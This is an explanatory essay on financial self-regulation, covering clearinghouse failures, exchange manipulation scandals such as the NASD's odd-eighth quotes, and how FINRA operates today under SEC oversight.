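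Kansas City copied Minneapolis in 1899, and Duluth followed in 1909. New York's coffee exchange rejected the idea, apparently more than once. Chicago's board, which handled more than 80% of American futures trading, set up its guarantor in 1925, and the guarantee took effect early the next year. Moser's account of members' incentives helps explain why some exchanges waited. Traders who had little margin to save and knew a lot about their trading partners gained least from a guarantee, and they would have had to help pay for other people's defaults. Weaker firms gained more because the old system tied up a lot of their money in deposits.

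### Paris sugar, 1974

Clearinghouses rarely fail completely. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts three such failures in the previous fifty years, in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. In each case, members could not meet their margin calls after weeks of unusually sharp price swings.

The Paris failure is the best documented, because *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2017) reconstructed it from archives that included the defaulting broker's accounts. Between November 1973 and November 1974, the price of sugar rose from 1,300 to 8,100 francs a ton. Many French retail investors bought sugar futures, and about 600 did so through a single broker, Nataf.

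The clearinghouse raised initial margin in step with the price, keeping it at about 10%, compared with 2% in London, but it charged every broker the same rate. Nataf's share of all open positions grew from 9% in January 1974 to 32% in October and 56% on the day it defaulted. The clearinghouse could demand extra margin from a particular broker but never did. It also set no limit on the size of a broker's position and had no default fund.

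The price of sugar began to fall on November 21. Exchange rules allowed it to drop by at most 300 francs a day. It reached that limit seven times by December 2, and when it did, investors who wanted to sell could not find buyers. Many stopped paying Nataf. Some had not known they could owe more margin. On November 25 Nataf's own account fell 2 million francs short, against initial margin of 74 million. The clearinghouse kept accepting Nataf's trades and did not declare a default until December 2, when the shortfall exceeded the initial margin.

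At that day's price the clearinghouse stood to lose 8.1 million francs, which its equity of 31.8 million could absorb. One more day of the maximum fall would have wiped out the equity. Sugar dealers offered to take over Nataf's entire position at the December 2 price, but the clearinghouse refused. It had backed closing the market and had invoked a rule meant for emergencies such as war. Under that rule, all contracts would settle at the average price of the previous twenty trading days, which was about 1,200 francs above the market price. Nataf would have been solvent again, and the clearinghouse would have lost nothing.

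Bignon and Vuillemey explain the refusal as a gamble. The clearinghouse's shareholders could lose at most 31.8 million francs, however far the price of sugar fell. If the gamble worked, they would lose nothing, and if it failed, the traders who had sold sugar would bear any losses beyond the 31.8 million. The clearinghouse therefore had the same interests as the defaulter, and its president also still had a brokerage firm with a small bet on rising prices.

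The same shareholders had seemed to favor caution while the market was booming. In the five trading days after the clearinghouse raised margins, its share price rose by an average of 2.3% relative to what the wider market's movements implied. Having capital at risk encouraged prudence only until a large loss was close. The delay was not the only problem, because daily price limits would have prevented the clearinghouse from selling all of Nataf's position within a few days even if it had acted at once.

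In 1975, France's highest administrative court overturned the market's closure, which left the clearinghouse unable to cover its losses. The sellers accepted 6,017 francs a ton, although sugar had by then fallen to about 1,500 and their contracts entitled them to much larger gains. Associations of sugar and beet producers, which wanted the market to reopen, contributed 15 million francs. The large shareholders sold their shares for one franc each, and the government bore no direct cost. The market reopened in January 1976 with a new clearinghouse.

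### Hong Kong futures, 1987

In Hong Kong, the government did help rescue the guarantor after share prices collapsed in October 1987. Brokers whose clients had bet on a rise in the Hang Seng, the city's main share index, could not meet their margin calls. The Hong Kong Futures Guarantee Corporation defaulted and stayed closed for four days, until the government put in HK$1 billion, according to BIS. The corporation's shareholders and the exchange's brokers supplied the other half of the HK$2 billion rescue loan, which a levy on later trades helped repay.

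The guarantee corporation had share capital of only HK$15 million, so its guarantee had never been worth much in a crash. Hong Kong had also divided responsibility among three bodies. The exchange admitted the brokers, a separate company cleared the trades and monitored positions, and the guarantee corporation bore the losses. Because the clearing company would not bear the losses from a dangerous position it missed, it lacked much of the incentive to monitor that Moser describes in the American clearinghouses.

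### Nasdaq Clearing, 2018

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trading on his own account, had bet that electricity prices in the Nordic countries and Germany would move closer together. In September 2018 they moved sharply apart, and he could not pay his margin call in full. Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish clearinghouse, declared him in default the next morning and auctioned his positions among four other members. The loss exceeded his collateral by €114 million, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). Nasdaq's own capital covered the first €7 million, and the other €107 million came from a €166 million default fund to which the surviving members had contributed. Buli (2021) reported for Reuters that these members had two business days to cover the loss or face default themselves.

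The guarantee held because the traders on the other side got their money, but Aas's margin did not cover his losses. Nasdaq had based his margin on the largest two-day price moves of the previous year, then given him a 50% discount on the assumption that German and Nordic prices would keep moving together, which was also what he was betting on. It also required no extra margin for his large share of a shrinking market, where a forced sale was bound to be expensive.

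Admission checks were weak too. *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), a decision by Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, found that Nasdaq set minimum capital by category of member, regardless of the size of a member's positions. Nasdaq checked members' finances once a year, using their latest annual reports. Aas was the only private individual among its clearing members. Municipalities and municipally owned companies were among those who shared the cost of his default.

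Nasdaq later paid members about €20 million and put their final losses at 250–350 million Swedish kronor. The Swedish regulator, Finansinspektionen, fined Nasdaq 300 million kronor, about €30 million. It also found that Nasdaq had hedged Aas's positions but had not disposed of them for ten months, although its press releases said it had closed them out. Nasdaq appealed, and told Buli that the default had shown room for improvement but that its system worked. A Stockholm court upheld the fine, according to the trade publication PostTrade 360.

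A much bigger default had caused less trouble ten years earlier. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, it held interest rate contracts with a nominal value of $9 trillion at one London clearinghouse. Closing them used up about a third of the margin Lehman had posted, and no other member lost anything. The clearinghouse could hedge the positions and find buyers because they were fairly balanced and the market for them was even larger. The size of a defaulting member's position therefore matters less to a clearinghouse than whether anyone else will take it over.

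### New York banks, 1907

A clearinghouse can also protect its members while leaving the wider market exposed. The New York Clearing House, founded in 1853, let banks exchange the checks they held on one another and pay only the difference, but it did not normally guarantee its members' debts. *Can the Financial Markets Privately Regulate Risk?* (Kroszner 1999) contrasts futures clearinghouses, whose members share risks permanently, with bank clearinghouses, whose members shared them only during panics.

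In October 1907 a group of speculators failed to corner the shares of a copper company, and depositors began withdrawing money from banks connected with them. One of these banks, the Mercantile National Bank, was a member of the clearinghouse. The other members examined its books and judged it solvent. They lent it money on condition that its president, the speculator F. Augustus Heinze, and its directors resign, and the run on the bank subsided.

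Trust companies had no such protection. They took deposits much as banks did but kept less cash in reserve. In 1903 the clearinghouse had told trust companies that cleared checks through a member bank to hold more cash, and most stopped using the clearinghouse instead. The Knickerbocker Trust Company, one of the city's largest, still cleared its checks through a member bank, which announced on October 21, 1907, that it would stop. The next day depositors withdrew about $8 million in a few hours, and Knickerbocker closed its doors.

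The run spread to other trust companies, and the financier J. P. Morgan had to organize emergency loans for them. On October 26 the clearinghouse began issuing loan certificates to its own members. A bank pledged assets to a committee and received certificates that it could use instead of cash to pay other members. All the members shared any losses. The clearinghouse issued about $100 million in certificates, which left members more cash for their customers. They still restricted withdrawals until January 1908, so a panic that had spread through companies outside the clearinghouse also hurt depositors at member banks. The clearinghouse admitted trust companies as members in 1911.

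## Why did governments step in?

Governments have usually stepped in only after a crash, a bankruptcy or an outside study exposed an exchange's failure to police its members. Customers can lose money from this kind of failure for years without knowing it, whereas a clearinghouse's failure is hard to miss because somebody doesn't get paid.

Private bodies failed to act for different reasons. Some leaders knew about the misconduct but had a conflict of interest, because they profited from it or wanted to protect a colleague. Others didn't know about it. Sometimes leaders had little reason to act because the losses fell on people outside the membership. The right remedy depends on the reason, since outsiders on the board can help with a conflict of interest but are little use to a body with no records of what its members are doing.

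### The New York Stock Exchange, 1929–1938

In the 1920s, groups of traders called pools would buy and sell a stock heavily to make it look popular, then sell their shares to the public at a higher price. In March 1929, a pool in the shares of RCA, the radio company, made almost $5 million in about a week. Michael Meehan's firm managed the pool. Meehan was also the exchange's specialist in RCA, the member responsible for keeping trading in that stock orderly. The exchange had banned fictitious sales since 1817, but the ban didn't cover the real trades that pools could use to move prices.

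Exchange members knew about the pools. Senate investigators later found that members had taken part in pools or similar arrangements in more than 100 stocks during 1929 alone. The exchange did little about the pools because its members earned profits and commissions from them, while the public bore most of the losses.

Share prices fell by almost 90% between September 1929 and July 1932, and Senate hearings then made the pools notorious. The exchange's president, Richard Whitney, insisted that it could govern itself. In February 1934, with a bill already before Congress, the exchange banned its members from joining manipulative pools. Congress still passed the Securities Exchange Act that June. The act outlawed the pools' main methods, created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and required exchanges to register with it. Exchanges continued to discipline their members, but the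 SEC could now change some of their rules.

Whitney's misconduct then became the best argument for supervision. He was a trustee of the exchange's Gratuity Fund, which supported the families of dead members, and he had used about $1 million of its bonds and cash to prop up his failing firm. In November 1937 a clerk told the other trustees that the assets were missing. Whitney's brother, a partner at J.P. Morgan, borrowed the money from another partner to replace them, and nobody told the SEC. Whitney's firm collapsed in March 1938, after the exchange's accountants found that he had also misused customers' securities, and he went to prison.

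The exchange as an institution didn't know about most of Whitney's thefts, partly because it didn't audit its members closely. But a few powerful people knew enough to ask questions, and they protected him. In the earlier condition for obedience, Whitney's rank lowered p, the chance that the exchange would catch and expel him.

The scandal ended the old guard's resistance to reform. The exchange replaced its governing committees of members with a smaller board that included representatives of the public. It also hired its first salaried president. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC, wanted the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" while exchanges did most of the regulating.

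### Manipulation on commodity exchanges

Stock pools mostly hurt outsiders, but manipulation on a commodity exchange could hurt members too. In a scheme called a corner, a trader might buy wheat for delivery in May and also buy up nearly all the wheat in the city's warehouses. The sellers who owe him wheat in May can't find any to deliver, so they have to pay whatever he asks to cancel their contracts.

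In *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges*, Pirrong (1995) found that ten exchanges took few measures against manipulation, if any, before laws banned it. He was testing some economists' argument that exchanges would prevent corners without government help because manipulation drives traders away.

He gives several reasons. An exchange loses business only from traders who leave, so its members can ignore the losses of those who would keep trading there. They can also ignore the harm to farmers and millers who never trade but rely on the exchange's prices. Competition between exchanges is often too limited to change this. Members also struggle to act together, because stopping a corner takes money from one group of traders and gives it to another. *Exchanges*, a study of how such markets are organized, similarly reports that exchanges have been better at cutting the cost of trading than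 at adopting useful rules that would shift large profits between groups.

The evidence suggests that an exchange's concern for its own business is not enough to prevent manipulation, but that doesn't mean a government agency has to watch every trade. Pirrong argues that penalties based on the harm done can deter manipulation efficiently. Congress relied partly on the exchanges. The Grain Futures Act of 1922 made them responsible for preventing manipulation as a condition of doing business, and a 1936 law made manipulation a crime and let the government limit the size of speculators' positions.

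### The missing quotes on Nasdaq

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, was already a supervised SRO when its most serious failure came to light in 1994. It both owned and regulated Nasdaq, an electronic stock market. Dealers called market makers posted a "bid", the price they would pay for a stock, and a higher "ask", the price they would sell it for. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask across all dealers was the inside spread, and most small customers had to pay it.

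Prices of most stocks moved in eighths of a dollar. If the best bid was $20½ and the best ask $20¾, a customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250. A dealer who offered to sell at $20⅝ would cut that loss in half. The average stock had 11 market makers, so at least one should have been willing to offer the better price.

But finance professors Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers in 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple, almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ or ⅞). This kept the inside spread at 25 cents or more. They compared the Nasdaq stocks' 1991 quotes with those for 100 stocks of similar price and company size on the New York and American stock exchanges. According to a summary in *Competition, Market Structure, and Market Imperfections* (Eisenbeiss,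 2002), odd eighths made up more than 40% of quotes on those exchanges and less than 16% on Nasdaq. Odd-eighth quotes in the 70 stocks lasted less than two minutes on average, while even-eighth quotes lasted 20 to 35 minutes. Differences in trading volume, volatility and company size could not explain the pattern.

Christie and Schultz suspected tacit collusion but had no direct proof. Newspapers reported their findings on May 26 and 27, 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) showed in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began using odd eighths on May 27 and that spreads fell by nearly half. The publicity may not have been the only cause, because an NASD executive had urged dealers at a May 24 meeting to narrow their spreads.

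Many economists doubted that so many dealers could collude. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior finance scholars, was skeptical that collusion could last. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, accepted that some traders had tried to fix prices but argued that they had failed. He reexamined stocks that had moved from Nasdaq to another exchange. After the move, spreads had fallen more for stocks quoted in even eighths, which others took as proof of collusion, but Benston traced the difference to 21 thinly traded stocks with very wide spreads. The NASD had once hired him to review Christie and Schultz's work, and a journal rejected his paper. Even so, his point that more than 500 firms could freely enter the market needs an answer.

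Dealers had little incentive to narrow spreads, partly because brokers often sent customers' orders to a particular dealer by prior arrangement. That dealer filled them at the best price anyone was quoting, so a dealer who narrowed the spread won few new orders but reduced every dealer's profit, including its own. Eisenbeiss adds that Nasdaq's screens made collusion easier to maintain, because every dealer could immediately see who had narrowed the spread.

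The strongest evidence came from investigators who could demand records. The SEC (1996) reviewed thousands of hours of traders' recorded phone calls and found that dealers followed a convention of quoting only in even eighths when their own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart. More than 80% of Nasdaq's main domestic stocks fitted this pattern. Dealers who broke the convention got angry phone calls, and some rivals refused to trade with them. Yet on Instinet, a private trading system where quotes were anonymous and did not affect the prices the public paid, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks.

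The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had met and agreed on the convention. Senior traders taught it to junior ones as the professional way to quote. The algorithms in the experiments described earlier also needed no explicit agreement to keep prices high.

### What the NASD knew

The NASD had known about the convention for at least four years before the study appeared. In June 1990 its Trading Committee discussed a letter in which the New York Stock Exchange had used Nasdaq's wide spreads to lure away a company. One member described the convention as an "ethic", and two others said dealers who narrowed spreads could expect phone calls. NASD lawyers and market surveillance staff attended the meeting. The committee decided that the "ethic" was a matter for the dealers' trade association.

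In June 1992, an NASD executive wrote a memo to senior management that described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price, but the NASD did not investigate. When the professors published their study, the NASD's chief operating officer, Richard Ketchum, called it "slanderous" in the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994).

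The NASD failed to act because of a conflict of interest. Market makers held most of the seats on the committees that wrote trading rules. Committees of members also decided whom to prosecute, judged the cases and voted on new applicants. The NASD ran special inspections of firms that used its automated system for small orders to trade against market makers who were slow to update their prices. It also put improper restrictions on new applicants that wanted to trade this way. But a customer whose market maker refused to honor a posted price had to file a written complaint, could wait months for a decision, and did not get the trade even after winning.

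The NASD had a second conflict of interest because it owned Nasdaq. It worried that wide spreads would make it lose listings, so it treated them as a commercial problem rather than as possible misconduct. The SEC, which had supervised the NASD throughout, accepted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

In August 1996 the SEC (1996) issued an order censuring the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the main findings. It did not fine the NASD, because the association had committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement. The order also contained 14 undertakings:

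| Aim | What the NASD had to do |
|---|---|
| Limit dealers' control | Give public and non-industry members at least half the seats on its boards and main committees; leave daily regulation to a separate subsidiary; have lawyers preside over disciplinary hearings; let staff decide whom to investigate and admit; apply uniform admission standards |
| See what dealers are doing | Record each order from receipt to completion, using synchronized clocks; check more closely how dealers handle orders; make trade reports more reliable |
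| Stop the abuses | Handle complaints about dishonored quotes during the trading day; propose a rule against coordinating quotes or retaliating against competitors; act against pricing conventions and harassment; rewrite or repeal a rule that discouraged narrow spreads |
| Check the NASD itself | Set up an independent internal audit staff; hire an outside consultant to report on progress |

The limit on spreads discouraged dealers from narrowing them, although it looked sensible. It capped each dealer's spread at 125% of the average of the three narrowest spreads in that stock. A dealer that narrowed its spread could therefore force its rivals to narrow theirs, which gave them another reason to pressure it.

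From January 1997, the SEC also made dealers display customers' orders that beat the dealers' own prices, so that the public could compete with them directly. Eisenbeiss found that spreads in Microsoft and Cisco narrowed after the new rules took effect. The dealers separately paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors.

### Why would a members' body enforce too little?

Market makers dominated the NASD, but even an SRO that served all its members equally would have reason to be lenient. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) showed this with a mathematical model. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) based an experiment on the model, with numbers that make the model easier to follow.

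A client gives a broker money to invest. The investment returns 200 if it goes well and 20 if it goes badly, and the client can't tell which has happened. A dishonest broker could receive 200, report 20 and keep the other 180. The client can discourage this by promising a bonus for reporting a good result. The SRO can also discourage it by investigating some reports of bad results, since a broker caught lying loses everything he took.

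The more often the SRO investigates, the smaller the bonus needs to be. If p is the chance of an investigation, the smallest bonus that keeps a broker honest in this example is

bonus = 180 × (1 − p)²

The square appears because the experiment's brokers dislike risk. If nobody investigates, the client has to offer the full bonus of 180. The bonus falls to about 83 if the SRO investigates 32% of bad results, and to about 20 if it investigates 67%.

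Brokers may compete fiercely for clients, but none can credibly offer to work honestly for less than this bonus. By investigating rarely, the SRO therefore raises all its members' incomes, much as a cartel would. It won't stop investigating, because high bonuses drive clients away. About 15% of potential clients take part with no investigations, 37% if the SRO investigates at the lower rate and 50% at the higher rate.

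Now suppose the government can investigate too, at four times the cost, after seeing what the SRO has done. Clients pay for all investigations. The table shows the payoffs to members and clients, in the experiment's points:

| Share of bad results the SRO investigates | Members and clients without government | Government's best response | Members and clients after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
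| None | 10 and 1 | Investigate 67% | 8 and 6 |
| 32% | 17 and 7 | Investigate another 32% | 10 and 9 |
| 67% | 11 and 13 | Investigate none | 11 and 13 |

If the government can't step in, the SRO chooses to investigate 32%, which earns its members 17 points. If the government can add its own investigations, the same choice earns them only 10, because the extra investigations cut the bonus from about 83 to about 23. The SRO does better to investigate 67% itself, which earns members 11, because its investigations cost clients less than the government's and so more clients take part. The government then adds no investigations, so the threat alone is enough to raise the SRO's rate.

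Van Koten and Ortmann had people play the roles of the SRO and the government, and the players' choices matched the model's predictions. The experiment shows that people respond to these incentives when they are shown the payoffs. Real committees must also deal with friendships, rivalries and incomplete information.

The NASD's record fits the model reasonably well. In 1991 it brought only two formal cases against large firms for failing to honor their quotes, followed by two in 1992, none in 1993 and two in 1994. After the SEC opened its formal inquiry in the fall of 1994, the number of these cases rose to 13 in 1995. Cases over late trade reports rose from 3 to 16. The New York exchange's ban on pools in February 1934 looks like a similar attempt to preempt the government, but it came too late.

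The same history shows two weaknesses in the model. It assumes that the government can see how hard the SRO is working, but the SEC opened its inquiry four years after the Trading Committee's discussion. The model also requires the threat to be believable. Before 1975, the SEC could do little to punish a negligent exchange except change its rules or revoke its registration, and closing a major exchange would have hurt the investors the SEC was trying to protect.

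### Britain gives up on its SROs

The Financial Services Act of 1986 built a system of SROs under public supervision. Investment firms generally had to join one of five SROs or get permission directly from the Securities and Investments Board, which oversaw the SROs. The board was itself a private company funded by the industry, but it used powers the government had delegated to it.

Two scandals damaged the system within a few years. After the media owner Robert Maxwell died in 1991, investigators found that he had taken more than £400 million from his companies' pension funds. The SRO for fund managers had authorized two of the firms that handled the money, but its checks had not uncovered the thefts. This was mainly a failure of knowledge, because the SRO had relied too heavily on what those firms told it.

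The second scandal affected far more people. From 1988, salespeople persuaded hundreds of thousands of workers to leave or turn down good workplace pensions and buy personal ones, which often left them worse off. Firms earned profits and their salespeople earned commissions, while customers bore losses they might not notice until they retired. The SROs responsible, whose members included insurers and financial advisers, were slow to stop the sales. The government had contributed to the problem by advertising personal pensions itself. Firms eventually had to provide more than £11 billion in compensation.

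In May 1997 a new government announced that a single regulator would replace the board and the SROs, partly because responsibility was split between them. The board became the Financial Services Authority, which took over the SROs' staff and, in December 2001, their legal powers. The CFA Institute (2013), an association of investment professionals, noted that other countries have also abandoned self-regulation. But Britain's single regulator failed to see how vulnerable the bank Northern Rock was before the run on it in 2007, and Parliament split up the regulator in 2013.

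### Nickel, 2022

Some British exchanges, including the London Metal Exchange (LME), kept their duty to run orderly markets after the SROs had gone. The LME belonged to a Hong Kong company with outside shareholders, not to its traders. Early on March 8, 2022, the price of nickel on the LME doubled within hours to more than $100,000 a ton. A Chinese producer, Tsingshan, had bet heavily that the price would fall, mostly through private contracts with banks. The LME could see the banks' positions on the exchange but not the full size of Tsingshan's bet.

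The exchange stopped trading at 8:15 that morning and canceled all of the day's nickel trades, worth about $12 billion, saying the market had become disorderly. At the morning's prices, its clearinghouse would have had to call for almost $20 billion in margin, and several members might have defaulted. Canceling the trades protected those members at the expense of traders who had sold nickel at the high prices. The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued for about $470 million in total, and the English courts ruled that the cancellation was lawful.

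The Financial Conduct Authority, which now regulates British markets, fined the LME £9.2 million in March 2025. The fine was the regulator's first against an exchange and concerned the LME's controls, not its decision to cancel the trades. Only junior staff were on duty in the early morning. They had not been trained to recognize a disorderly market and did not alert senior managers as the price climbed. They also suspended the limits that rejected orders too far from the latest price, which sped up the rise.

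The regulator's findings suggest that ignorance was the main cause of the failure that morning, though Elliott and others saw the cancellation as favoritism toward members. The LME has since introduced daily price limits, and it now requires members to report their private contracts so that it can see large bets sooner.

### Public regulators miss fraud too

Replacing an SRO with a government agency removes the members' influence over enforcement, but the agency may still fail to find out what they are doing. In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, a broker who had once chaired Nasdaq, confessed that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid old clients with new clients' money. His clients' statements showed a total of about $65 billion, almost all of it fictitious.

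Irwin (2012) notes in *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets* that neither the SEC nor FINRA uncovered Madoff's scheme. The SEC had less excuse than FINRA. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had examined or investigated his firm several times. Its staff caught him in contradictions but accepted his explanations.

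Critics of government regulation argue that agencies rarely lose their powers after such failures. The Cato Institute (2003), a libertarian research organization, complained that Washington usually responds to failed regulation with more regulation. But the Madoff fraud is not a good argument for self-regulation either. An article from the Mercatus Center points out that his firm was registered only as a broker-dealer for most of the fraud, which put it within FINRA's jurisdiction. FINRA also failed to respond properly to five credible tips, one of them from the SEC, about a fraud by the financier Allen Stanford.

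According to the same article, a government agency that leaves daily regulation to an SRO loses touch with the industry. An agency that no longer inspects firms or writes detailed rules may not know enough to judge whether the SRO is doing its job. That weakens the threat on which DeMarzo and colleagues' model depends.

The SEC's examiners had no stake in Madoff's business, so more independence would not have helped them. They needed evidence that did not come from him. He claimed to be trading billions of dollars' worth of shares, and the central depository that keeps records of share ownership could have told them that he held almost none.

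## How does a supervised self-regulatory organization work today?

FINRA writes and enforces rules for securities brokers in the United States, but the SEC can reject its rules and overturn its penalties. It is a private nonprofit formed in 2007 when the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, told Congress that no federal official appoints its board or staff (*Statement Before the Subcommittee on Capital Markets*, 2023).

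### Members, money and penalties

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels normally has to close its brokerage business. In 2023 FINRA had close to 3,400 member firms. It has no authority over investment advisers, mutual funds or banks, even when they belong to the same corporate group as a broker.

FINRA spends more than $1 billion a year and gets no money from taxpayers. Members pay regulatory fees, and FINRA also charges for some services and data. It has to file every change in its fees with the SEC. For example, FINRA's *Rule Filings* for 2026 include a request to pause a fee on trading. FINRA accounts for fines separately and limits their use to purposes such as investor education, which reduces the temptation to balance its budget by fining members.

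FINRA can fine members, order them to repay customers, bar individuals from the industry and expel firms. In 2023 it expelled two firms partly because they had traded excessively in older customers' accounts to earn commissions. Under rules introduced in 2021 and 2022, it can also place extra obligations on firms that have not yet done enough to deserve expulsion. It compares firms' records of misconduct and other warning signs with those of their peers, and can require the worst, for example, to make a deposit that they can't withdraw without FINRA's consent.

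FINRA's new disciplinary actions fell by 14.4% in 2025, according to Ascent RegTech's *FINRA Progress Report* (2026). Ascent, which sells compliance software, took this as a sign of deregulation. But cases can also fall because members behave better or because FINRA resolves more problems informally.

### From proposal to rule

FINRA's Rule 2210 governs what brokers may tell the public. For years it barred most predictions of how an investment would perform, because a salesperson could use an optimistic forecast to sell almost anything. Early in 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it relax this ban.

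FINRA's board approves significant proposals before they go to the SEC, often after members and the public have commented on a draft. For example, FINRA asked for comments on its day-trading rules, which required frequent traders to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. The board approved a replacement in September 2025, and FINRA (2025) reported that the new version took account of comments from firms and investors.

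The SEC then publishes the proposal and holds its own comment period. The SEC's *Comments on FINRA Rulemaking* (2026) lists letters about Rule 2210 from state securities regulators, fund managers and investment advisers, among others. FINRA replied to the comments and amended its proposal on June 30 (FINRA, 2026). The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose lawyers represent investors in disputes with brokers, wrote to the SEC about the amended version on July 24. The SEC approved the rule on October 15.

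By law, the SEC must approve a proposal that is consistent with the securities laws and reject one that isn't. It has at most 240 days after publication to decide. It can't rewrite the proposal itself, but its staff can press FINRA for changes. If the SEC wants a rule that FINRA won't propose, it can add to or delete from FINRA's rulebook through its own public rulemaking.

Some rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. Cook told Congress that most proposals need SEC approval first, but six of the ten entries in the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* docket between October 15 and November 23, 2026, concern rules that took effect on filing. Several were minor, such as an extension of a temporary exception for reporting overnight trades, though one covered the treatment of binary options, which pay a fixed sum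 or nothing.

### Who can order, edit or block a rule?

Congress has set up similar arrangements in other industries. The National Futures Association (NFA) regulates firms that handle futures trades for customers, under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards that keep the power grid running, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority writes rules on doping and track safety, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). All four agencies can block a rule, but their other powers differ:

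| Private body | Agency | Can the agency order a new rule? | Can the agency edit a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | SEC | Yes, by adding it to FINRA's rulebook | Yes, through its own rulemaking |
| NFA | CFTC | Yes, on subjects listed in the law | Yes, on those subjects, if NFA refuses |
| NERC | FERC | Yes, but NERC writes the text | No, it has to send the rule back |
| Horseracing Authority | FTC | Yes, by adding it to the Authority's rules | Yes, since December 2022 |

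FERC's powers suit subjects that the industry's engineers understand better than the government does. In April 2013, gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. The following March, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for protecting critical sites against physical attack, and left the industry to work out what utilities would have to do. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November.

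The CFTC usually takes a lighter approach. NFA's rules can take effect ten days after it submits them unless the CFTC decides to review them. NFA also makes firms join in an unusual way, by barring its members from doing customer business with any firm that should belong to NFA but doesn't. A firm that stays out therefore loses access to most of the industry.

### From examination to federal court

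Eric Smith founded a financial company in 1998, owned most of it and ran it. One of its subsidiaries was a broker that belonged to FINRA, but Smith never registered with FINRA himself. Between 2010 and 2015 he managed three debt offerings and directed the broker's representatives to sell the bonds. The documents for the last offering contained false or misleading statements about the company's finances, and four investors put in $130,000.

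A routine FINRA examination and investor complaints revealed this, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). FINRA charged Smith with fraud and other violations. When someone contests such charges, a panel led by a FINRA hearing officer decides the case. Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee with members from inside and outside the industry. The council's decision normally becomes final unless FINRA's board chooses to review it.

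FINRA ordered Smith to pay back the $130,000 and barred him from working with any member firm. He appealed to the SEC, which can reduce or cancel FINRA's penalties but can't increase them. The SEC upheld both the repayment order and the bar.

Smith then appealed to a federal court, the Sixth Circuit. He did not dispute the findings of fraud but argued that a private body could not discipline someone who had never joined it. In *Eric S. Smith v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the judges rejected this argument because the law also covers people "associated with" a member. Smith controlled a member firm, so FINRA could punish him whether or not he had registered.

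Smith's other argument, that he should have had a jury trial, could cause FINRA more trouble. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people whom the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury trial when it seeks to fine them. The Sixth Circuit refused to decide whether Smith had the same right because he had not raised the question before the SEC, but the majority added that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury. If a later court agrees, FINRA may no longer be able to decide some of its most serious cases itself.

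The court issued its final opinion in June 2026, more than ten years after the conduct at issue. Several layers of review protect members from an unfair committee, but they also delay the final decision.

### Antitrust law and the power to exclude

Competitors who agree not to deal with someone may violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. An exchange therefore risks violating the Act when it expels a member or tells its members to avoid an outsider.

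Harold Silver, a broker in Dallas, did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but relied on private telephone lines to several of its members. In 1959 the exchange ordered those members to disconnect the lines. It gave Silver no warning or hearing and refused to tell him why. His business suffered, and he sued.

The Supreme Court ruled for Silver in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). It accepted that exchanges need to discipline their members, and that securities law could therefore excuse some conduct that antitrust law would otherwise forbid, but only where this was necessary to make the securities law work. Nothing in that law required the exchange to punish Silver without telling him the charges or hearing his reply. The SEC also had no power at the time to review how an exchange applied its rules in a particular case, so Silver could not have asked it to correct a mistake.

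In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), an investor challenged the exchange's fixed commissions. Price-fixing is normally among the clearest violations of antitrust law, but the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply because the SEC supervised the commissions. Congress had given the SEC power over the rates, and the SEC had been reviewing them for years. The SEC abolished fixed commissions that same year.

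A private club without a government supervisor can still expel members. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a cooperative of office-supply stores, expelled a member without a hearing. In 1985 the Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete.

These cases create a dilemma for a private club. Expulsion is most effective when the member has nowhere else to do the same business, but that is also when a court is most likely to find it anticompetitive. A club whose expulsions have this effect therefore needs fair procedures, and government supervision makes the club much safer from antitrust suits.

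### Can a private body exercise public power?

Government backing raises a constitutional problem. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give a private body power to regulate others unless a government agency controls how the body uses that power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940, the Court upheld a system in which producers proposed minimum coal prices but a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

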